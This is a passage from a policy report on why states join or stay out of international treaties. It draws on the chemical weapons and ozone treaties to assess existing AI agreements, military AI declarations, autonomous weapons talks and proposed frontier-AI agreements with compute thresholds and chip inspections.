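The plan's target of universal membership by 2007 was too ambitious. The chemical treaty has had 193 parties since 2018, and TASS reported the same number in November 2026. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) describes the organisation's dealings with the four states that have not joined. Israel sent six observers to the members' yearly conference, where its ambassador made a statement. Egyptian diplomats keep in touch with the OPCW, while North Korea did not answer it. All three governments already understand the treaty.

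South Sudan, by contrast, has raised no reported objection, and it sent two observers and attended a briefing in Brussels. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2023 but has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is the order we would expect if it were short of capacity.

### Trade limits on non-parties

The chemical treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how easily someone could turn them into weapons and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar explain the rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

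| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and their last-stage ingredients, with little or no other use | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned since the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997 |
| 2: significant risk, not made commercially in large quantities | Thiodiglycol for dyeing textiles; a flame retardant called DMMP | Allowed with a certificate of end use for three years; banned in both directions since 29 April 2000 |
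| 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene for plastics; triethanolamine for cosmetics and cement | Exports allowed if the receiving state certifies the use |

Schedule 1 chemicals are hard to trade even between parties. A party may acquire them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and may hold no more than a tonne in total. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, and the receiving state can't pass the chemical on to a third state. Exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party requires a certificate that lists the final users and the quantities and includes a promise that nobody will re-export the chemicals.

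Of the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions, the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members was the one that could hurt an ordinary economy. The OPCW argued in 2003 that it put African non-members at a disadvantage just as the United States was offering duty-free access to African textiles, because a dyeing plant in a non-member state could not legally import thiodiglycol from a member. The plant could hardly buy it elsewhere, since members already had about 98 percent of the world's chemical industry. In the terms of Barrett's model, the group imposing the penalty was large enough for it to hurt non-members.

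There is little evidence that the trade ban persuaded any state to join. Rautenbach and Kumar, who worked for the OPCW, assert that the trade rules promoted membership, but they name no state that joined because of them. The dates on which states submitted their documents for joining offer a rough test. Kazakhstan, Colombia, Malaysia and Yugoslavia all did so between 23 March and 20 April 2000, just before the ban began, and no other state did until August. At the average pace of 1999 and 2000, about one state would have done so in those four weeks.

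The trade ban may have hurried one or two governments that already intended to join. Kazakhstan, Colombia, Malaysia and Yugoslavia all deposited their membership documents in the weeks before it began, but the treaty binds a new member only on the thirtieth day after deposit. Kazakhstan became a party on 22 April, a week before the ban. Colombia missed the date by six days, and Malaysia and Yugoslavia by three weeks, though they may still have wanted to keep the interruption short. OPCW staff had already visited Kazakhstan and Yugoslavia the year before, and five other states had joined in May and June 1999, when no trade deadline was near.

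The ban did not bring in the rest. Seventeen African states were still outside at the end of 2002, more than two years after it began. About a third of all non-members at that time were islands with 200,000 people or fewer, and probably few of them had much use for industrial dyeing chemicals. Israel has a substantial chemical industry, but it has stayed outside and accepted the restrictions for more than 25 years.

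### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave trade penalties a much stronger reputation in environmental diplomacy. But the chemicals it phases out were an established technology. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators since the 1930s, so governments knew what they were giving up. The protocol is therefore a better guide to how incentives work than to how states treat a technology whose value nobody can yet estimate.

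The treaty needed 11 ratifications to enter into force, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. This guaranteed that any trade restrictions would start with most of the market behind them. It took effect in January 1989, and the restrictions followed in stages:

- From January 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-parties.
- From January 1993, members could not export CFCs to non-parties.
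- From May 1993, members could not import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-parties.

Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol considered a further ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but in 1993 the parties decided that customs officers could not enforce it. The treaty also let members trade normally with a non-party that could show it was following the rules, so the trade penalty depended on a state's conduct as well as on whether it had joined.

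Poor countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out because they expected demand for refrigerators to grow enormously. In June 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover poor countries' extra expense of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India a year later.

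South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade measures. It had been expanding its production of CFCs, but it exported cars and appliances to countries that had joined the protocol, and it would have lost part of that market by staying out. It acceded in February 1992 and took no money from the fund.

The individual cases roughly fit Barrett's view that the trade restrictions did most to bring states in. China also exported appliances, and both it and India joined shortly before the ban on products from non-parties was due. But the funding and the trade restrictions arrived within about three years of each other, so the timing of accessions can't show what either would have done alone. The effect of the grace period is clearer. It was not enough to bring in China and India, which rejected the treaty when the grace period was the main inducement.

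Membership became universal in September 2009, when Timor-Leste joined, 22 years after the treaty opened. As with the weapons treaties, the last to join were mostly small or new states that needed time and attention. Penalties and factories had little to do with their decisions.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules had more force than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, probably because they restricted finished goods that non-parties wanted to sell. The Convention restricts trade in a short list of chemicals, and its members agreed in May 2000 to exempt mixtures containing small amounts of them and consumer goods packaged for retail sale. A non-party can no longer import the textile-dyeing chemical thiodiglycol from a member, but it can still export clothing to members.

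The protocol also had advantages that did not come from its text. Large producers such as DuPont were developing substitutes and stood to profit from a ban on the old chemicals. For some rich countries, the benefit of fewer skin cancers was large enough to justify acting even if others did not. A penalty that persuades hesitant governments to join a treaty they find tolerable may have little effect on a government that considers the treaty dangerous.

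### Members without laws

One objection to easy ways of increasing membership is that they add states to a treaty without changing what happens inside those states. Feakes warned in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's study that joining "counts for little" if a state then fails to carry out the treaty at home.

The chemical treaty's figures partly support him. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) covers the laws every member should have, including a ban that applies to private persons, penalties for breaking it and controls on listed chemicals. By July 2025, 130 of the 193 members had reported a complete set, 36 had some of the laws, and 27 had none or had not reported any. About a third of the members had therefore not reported a complete set 28 years after the treaty entered into force.

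Progress is slow. Two years earlier, 128 states had complete laws, 33 had partial laws and 32 had reported none, according to OPCW (2024). Since then, the number without reported laws had fallen by five, but the number with complete laws had risen by only two. The OPCW's members had foreseen the problem, since they adopted an action plan on national laws in the same month of 2003 as the one on membership. The OPCW's staff review draft laws and pair experienced national offices with weaker ones. In the latest reporting year, they also invited four senior decision-makers from one country to learn why they should pass a bill. Of the 27 states without reported laws, only nine answered the OPCW's yearly request for information.

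Missing laws also weaken the trade controls. Rautenbach and Kumar note that the amounts members report exporting often do not match what other members report importing. One suspected cause is that some governments have no legal power to collect the data from companies.

The figures don't show when the 63 states with incomplete laws joined, so they can't establish that states recruited after 2003 are worse members than earlier ones. Some gaps are also more serious than others. An island with no chemical plants and no laws to implement the treaty is a smaller danger than Syria, which had joined under threat of attack. In November 2023, the treaty's members decided that Syria still possessed and used chemical weapons, and agreed to restrict chemical exports to it (OPCW 2023).

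Still, a state without an implementing law is usually better inside a treaty than outside it. A member has to explain why it has no law, receives a letter every year and can ask for legal help. All but one of the 193 members have at least named a national authority, which gives the others a point of contact. The objection to admitting such states is strongest where recruiters relax the treaty's duties to get a state to sign, because those duties are hard to restore later.

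### Matching remedies to obstacles

Trade measures and outreach do little to reduce states' fear of rivals. The best-known attempt to address that fear directly is the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Ukraine had inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and its parliament wanted security guarantees before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and Ukraine joined the treaty the same day. These promises were only part of the bargain, since Ukraine also received American money for dismantling the weapons and Russian fuel for its power stations, and it had never had full control over the warheads. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching a full invasion in 2022, which gives other governments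 reason to doubt similar promises now.

Allowing reservations has had mixed results too. A reservation helped El Salvador join the smuggling protocol, but Britain stayed out of the Oviedo convention on biomedicine even though it could have made one.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Best case | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and visits | Ignorance, low priority | Tuvalu joined the BWC five months after a workshop | Moderate: chemical treaty accessions slowed when outreach money ran out and recovered when efforts resumed | Chad received visits and is still outside the BWC |
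| Help with drafting laws | Lack of legal staff | Comoros ratified the chemical treaty six months after a visiting team that included a lawyer | Weak: a few cases, with other help given at the same time | A third of chemical treaty members still lack complete laws |
| Money | Expense of complying | China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after the creation of its fund | Fairly strong, but trade bans were approaching | Donors can fall behind, as Russia did with its contributions to the fund |
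| Trade penalty | Free-riding, commercial interest | South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol to protect its exports | Fairly strong for the ozone treaty, thin for the chemical treaty | Israel has accepted the chemical trade ban since 2000 |
| Security assurance | Fear of a rival | Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 | One prominent case, with money and fuel included | Russia attacked Ukraine despite its promise |
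| Reservations or phased duties | Conflict with existing law, slow adjustment | El Salvador accepted the smuggling protocol within its means | Weak: such states might have joined anyway | Britain stayed outside the Oviedo convention; a grace period alone did not win over China or India |

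## Who has joined the AI agreements that exist

Outreach, money and trade limits helped bring states into treaties that were already in force. The main treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's AI convention, is not yet in force. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the news site Eunews reported that the organization's secretary general hoped ratifications would quickly follow. More than two years later, the convention has two of the five ratifications it needs.

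### What the AI convention requires

The convention covers AI that public authorities use, directly or through contractors. Suppose a country joined and its welfare office used AI to decide who receives a benefit. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the duties, the office would have to assess the risks to people's rights and repeat the assessment over time. It would have to keep records on the system and give rejected applicants enough information to challenge the decision. It would also have to tell people when they were dealing with software, and the country would need an authority that could hear complaints.

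Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to other companies or take different measures that serve the same purpose. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the rules to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU.

This choice resulted largely from American pressure. Javadi reports in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the United States and its non-European allies asked for it, and that the EU gave way because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks.

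The convention's exemptions are broad. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A government that joins the convention gives up no weapons and can keep its intelligence agencies' AI outside the rules. Fear of military rivals should therefore have little effect on the decision to join, which makes the convention a useful test of how much the other obstacles matter.

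### Who may sign, and who has

Until the convention enters into force, only the Council of Europe's 46 members, the 11 other states that took part in drafting it, and the EU may sign it. After that, any other state will need an invitation, to which every party must agree. China, India and Brazil have had no chance to join, so their absence is not evidence that they object to the text.

| Who may sign | Number | Signed | Ratified |
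|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| Non-members that helped draft the text | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the convention individually. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and under EU law a treaty that the EU concludes also binds its member states. But the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three that must come from the Council's members. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first of those members to ratify. The convention still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from the Council's members, and in practice those two will have to come from outside the EU.

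Ten eligible states outside the EU have not signed the AI convention. Four are Council of Europe members: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. The other six (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) helped write the convention. Elsig and Milewicz found that taking part in negotiations made states only slightly more likely to sign, and the AI convention is at least consistent with that finding.

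Some websites wrongly report that the convention is in force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that Britain, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. None of the three has ratified it, and France has not signed it. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the official count of ratifications.

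### Why ratification is taking so long

Governments have said little about the delay. The best official evidence comes from North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026. The news site Meta.mk reported at the time that ministries, experts and civil society groups would take part in a legal analysis and changes to national law before ratification. This suggests that the delay comes from ordinary domestic procedure.

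The EU took 20 months to ratify the convention, although it already had a detailed AI law and faced little opposition. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, and member states' governments then had to give final approval. Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than 11 months. States that signed on the first day will not reach the median wait for environmental treaties until about May 2027.

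A second explanation is overlap with the AI Act, which helped the EU but may slow other countries down. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's summary of an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, the EU could ratify first because it already had the Act to build on. The EU confirmed in its declaration that it will carry out the convention mainly through that law. Seven of the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed are candidates to join the EU, and three more (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) adopt much of its market law. Their ministries could sensibly wait and change national law once, for both the Act and the convention. However, no government has given this as its reason, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, also a candidate, did not wait.

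The third explanation is the change in American policy. The United States signed the convention four months before President Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back, in January 2025. This suggests that his government has little interest in ratifying, but the signature still stands. The convention can enter into force without the United States, so American policy does not directly explain why Norway or Switzerland has not yet ratified it.

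Jimoh suggests a fourth reason, again by inference. Governments may be wary of how the convention will be interpreted, especially if their competitors are not taking on similar duties. Once it is in force, its parties will meet to review how each carries it out. Over time they could settle what its broad principles mean, although they will not form a court or be able to impose penalties. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, and signatories already get credit for supporting it.

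The fourth explanation, fear of monitoring, doesn't fit the present count of two ratifications very well. Reviews start only after the fifth ratification, so a government that disliked them could ratify second or third, take the credit and face no review for the time being. If fear of monitoring were the main obstacle, ratifications should stall at four. A government might still stay away because it expected enough others to ratify for reviews to start.

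Domestic procedure is the only one of these explanations supported by official evidence, and ordinary delays would be enough to account for there being only two ratifications so far. Norway signed on the first day and volunteered to apply the rules to companies, so it will be a better test of this than the United States. If Norway still has not ratified in 2028, procedure will be a much less convincing reason.

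### The World AI Cooperation Organization

States have moved faster on a Chinese proposal. On 16 July 2026, 29 of them signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in the city. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more signed two weeks later, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38.

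China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the official text of its decision, less than four months after the signing. It has supposedly been reviewing the nuclear test ban for decades.

Russia followed within weeks. Its cabinet accepted the agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, the news agency Tatar-inform reported. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that both the cabinet's decision and the agreement itself took effect on 26 November. The report may confuse the two, so it is uncertain whether the organization legally exists yet.

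The agreement seems to demand little. Klerk.ru lists the organization's tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. None of these tasks limits what a member may build. The business newspaper Yicai reported that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry promised practical cooperation and training for countries of the global South. Poor states usually face extra work when joining a treaty, but this one offers them help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect such an agreement to attract members quickly, and its membership shows little about whether the same governments would accept restrictions.

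*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU member was among Waico's original signatories. Rivalry with China is an obvious explanation. The day after the signing, President Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the article describes as a rebuke to Washington. But rich countries also have less use for an organization that mainly offers training and technology. Either motive would explain the absences, so the membership list can't show which one kept these countries out.

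Very few states have been free to choose between the Shanghai agreement and the European convention, although the two look like rivals. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all the original signatories to the Shanghai agreement. Of these and the eight that followed in July, only Georgia and Serbia are currently eligible to sign the Council of Europe's convention as well. Georgia has signed both, while Serbia has signed only the Shanghai agreement. Two countries are too few to show whether the agreements compete for members, as the two cybercrime treaties may.

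### The declaration on military AI

The European convention does not cover defence. Governments have discussed military AI at a separate series of summits. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on 5 February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

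The declaration is not legally binding, so no parliament had to approve it and no state needed a new law. Its commitment to share information on national oversight applied only "where consistent with national security". Fifty countries sent delegations to Spain but declined to sign. Neither ignorance nor a blocked ratification can explain their refusal, and lack of capacity probably explains little of it.

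Although the Netherlands signed, its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. His description fits an assurance game at least as well, because he did not claim that governments would refuse limits their adversaries had also accepted.

About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed texts at the earlier summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Delegates also said tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. Both changes came between the second and third summits, so their effects on the drop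 from about 60 countries to 35 cannot be separated.

Governments have continued to issue declarations. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (10 November 2026), a diplomatic statement on frontier models, affirms a common responsibility for safety and argues that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

### Autonomous weapons: a dispute over whether to negotiate

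Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once a person switches it on, selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Not all such weapons use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict. The laws of war already apply to these weapons. States disagree about whether to add specific bans and limits, probably as a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

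That convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a negotiation before it begins. At a review conference in December 2021, after eight years of discussion, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing those negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

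In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be binding. The Dutch chair presented successive drafts, and the number of states that supported using them as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, about 55 percent of its membership. These figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign for a treaty.

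Larger figures also circulate, but they measure different things.

| Number of states | What they supported | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument | October 2026 |
| 130 | A binding instrument in general | By September 2026 |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a fairly short time | November 2026 |
| 76 | Negotiating from the existing text | By September 2026 |

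The number of supporters mostly falls as the commitment becomes more specific. This does not mean that 87 governments backed the resolution and then objected to the text, because the General Assembly has far more members than the weapons convention and many states never spoke. The monitors recorded statements from only 49 countries at the March 2026 session. A small mission in Geneva may have nobody to send, so lack of staff probably lowers the count of supporters.

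The governments resisting a treaty know the subject well and have the lawyers to discuss it at length, so a lack of expertise does not explain their opposition. Russia and the United States were among the five countries that spoke most often in March. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

The next review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".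 The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The parties have made progress since 2021, as they now have an agreed set of elements and a task with a deadline. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

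It is hard to tell whether the opponents fear their rivals or want an advantage over them. Fear is reasonable because a drone that a soldier steers can look the same from the outside as one that picks its own targets. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much control humans had over a particular attack. A government willing to accept a ban that everyone observed might therefore still doubt that its rivals would comply. China's position in 2021 would not have reassured such a government. According to Human Rights Watch, China favoured new law only on the use of these weapons, which would have left states free to develop and stockpile them.

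Supporters could negotiate outside the consensus forum, as willing states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which Human Rights Watch cites as precedents. The result would probably resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Javadi accepts that outcome for AI more generally. He argues that a binding UN treaty with few members is better than a weak one with many, because the members can then try to recruit the rest. Most of the world's states did join the landmine treaty that way, but the United States, Russia and China never have.

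### The 118 states outside every initiative

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. Those 118 make up about 61 percent of UN members.

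The count of 118 states is weak evidence of reluctance, because most of them had never received an invitation, and a government cannot join the G7 without one. The count does not show how many would have joined if invited. The obstacle was exclusion from the drafting, which was also India's complaint about the Budapest Convention.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Some states that were previously left out, such as Laos, Lesotho and Zambia, have also signed the Shanghai agreement. Every government can use the UN dialogue to argue for its own approach to AI, as Klerk.ru reports Russia is doing. But the panel only assesses evidence and the dialogue is only for discussion, so a state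 can take part in both without accepting any duty about how it builds or uses AI.

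## What could keep states out of a frontier-AI agreement

No existing AI agreement limits how powerful a system a state may build. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, and the drafts show roughly what governments would have to accept.

Most of these drafts use a compute threshold, meaning that their rules apply to any training run that takes more than a set number of arithmetic steps, such as 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Drafters use computation as a rough proxy for danger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

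Older treaties can show only by analogy how states would respond to a frontier-AI agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which old policies would not work.

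### Three designs

The strictest design is a 15-article draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less computation than DeepSeek used to train a leading Chinese model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

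To check compliance, the parties would track AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and could send inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder agreement, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would leave it to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to set and revise the threshold of computing power above which the rules apply. Developers above the threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and governments would have to pause a project if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Cloud companies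 would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used.

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify whole countries. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, a country could be certified only if it met international standards and restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

| | Superintelligence draft | Conditional safety treaty | Certification plan |
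|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed from 10²² | Left to AI safety institutes | 10²⁴ FLOP suggested |
| Main duty | Stop large training runs and some research | Audit large models and pause dangerous ones | License developers and meet common standards |
| Verification | Chip registers, resident inspectors, challenge inspections | Company reports, chip tracking, inspections | Certification of each country |
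| States outside | No AI chips or chip-making machines; possible attack | No penalty specified | Restricted trade in AI products |

The thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach the lowest threshold in less than 18 hours and the highest in about 20 years. A state could therefore support "a compute threshold" without knowing whether it would affect a university laboratory or only a few companies.

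### Which states matter, and for what

| Role | States | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | American models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones |
| Chip suppliers | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States | Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips; the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them |
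| Data-centre hosts | The United States, China and about 30 others | The United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in a 2025 dataset, China 15 percent |
| The rest | Most of Africa, Latin America, the Pacific and Central Asia | About 160 states |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) gives the seven-month lead, and the chip figures come from Scher and colleagues. The dataset, from the research group Epoch AI, covers only a sample of the world's large AI computers. Researchers at Oxford University counted about 32 countries with specialized AI data centres in 2025. Companies have built a lot since then, so the number of host countries may be higher now.

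### What a state without a data centre would owe

If Velia, the hypothetical country from earlier sections, had no large data centre, it would have almost nothing to do under the conditional safety treaty. No developer or cloud company there would be large enough for the treaty's requirements to apply.

The superintelligence draft would give Velia's officials much more work. They would have to look for clusters above the 16-chip limit, which three ordinary eight-chip servers in one university building would exceed. Velia would have to create or empower an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish banned research. It would also have to protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, send a representative to the body that classifies research, and control exports of advanced chips to non-parties.

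Velia's officials could work out some of this from the text, because the chip limit and the thresholds are numbers. The research ban is much vaguer, covering work that would "materially advance toward ASI". The draft defines ASI (artificial superintelligence) as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ministry could not easily tell whether a doctoral thesis on more efficient training was legal. The draft also leaves many definitions to annexes that nobody has written, and the head of the technical body could change a threshold overnight, with the change lasting up to 30 days.

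The record of the BWC suggests that some governments would assume an AI agreement did not concern them. Andorra and Guyana saw little reason to join a ban on weapons they did not have. But a germ-weapons programme takes years to build, whereas a company can ship a cluster of chips to Velia in weeks, so an AI agreement that was irrelevant to a country could become relevant within months.

### Registers, inspectors and model tests

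| Task | What it requires | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Location, type, quantity and serial numbers within 120 days, updated every 90 days; 14 days' notice before moving chips | Customs and tax officials, using sales records from chip makers |
| Inspecting data centres | Site access, cameras, power readings, and staff who can tell training from ordinary use | The agreement's technical body, or American and Chinese inspectors |
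| Evaluating models | Testers with access to a model's inner workings and security clearance | AI safety institutes, mostly in rich countries |
| Auditing security and management | Document reviews and staff interviews | Accredited private firms |

The first two rows are based on the superintelligence draft, and the other two are based on the conditional treaty. Membership dues would not keep states out under the draft, because only Executive Council members would pay for the regular budget.

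Testers are the scarcest resource. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in March 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or something similar. China had no single official one, though researchers had found five Chinese bodies that together did comparable work. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. Regional institutes could serve states that had none. But even the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

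The chemical weapons treaty suggests that states would struggle to meet the AI draft's 120-day deadline for a full chip register. About a third of the treaty's members had not reported a complete set of national laws 28 years after it took effect. This comparison overstates the difficulty for states with no clusters, which could submit an empty register, but it may understate the difficulty for states that host them, because chips are easier to move and hide than a chemical plant.

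Experience with the chemical treaty also suggests that a state with nothing to inspect would find it easy to join an AI agreement, but that would change once someone offered the state a data centre.

### Washington, Beijing and the chip makers

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. Their positions have moved a little since. According to Axios, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. China, in its statement a day later, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. As announced, neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

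Trump also opposes a halt. He said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord that he and six technology companies signed the same day is voluntary and binds no state. It is closer to the conditional treaty than to a ban because it covers internal controls and outside auditors.

Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to their agreement, in which the two governments would start with joint declarations, secure channels and confidential reports on their most important systems, and negotiate limits only later. The incident channel resembles one of the early steps. It is impossible to judge after a few months whether it will lead any further. Cold War hotlines are an imperfect guide because they connected governments that controlled their own arsenals, whereas private companies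 build most frontier AI.

A halt would require the United States to give up its technological lead, as the draft's supporters admit. China's position is harder to predict. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The analogy fits India or France better than China. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, whereas China is only months behind the United States and would have a veto on the Executive Council. India and France would have neither the lead nor the veto.

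The two powers would also have to believe each other's declarations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors once distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Only one of them was banned, and the inspectors could identify it by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is harmless. The superintelligence draft partly avoids this problem by counting chips, which are physical objects, but inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were doing. Armies and intelligence agencies would want their data centres exempt, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which are the sites a rival would worry about most.

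Chip-supplying states have a commercial reason to stay out of an agreement that follows the strict design. The design bans research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, which is much of what TSMC, ASML and South Korea's SK Hynix do. The three companies employ about 175,000 people. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Every sale of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the Council's consensus, so China could block a Dutch sale to South Korea.

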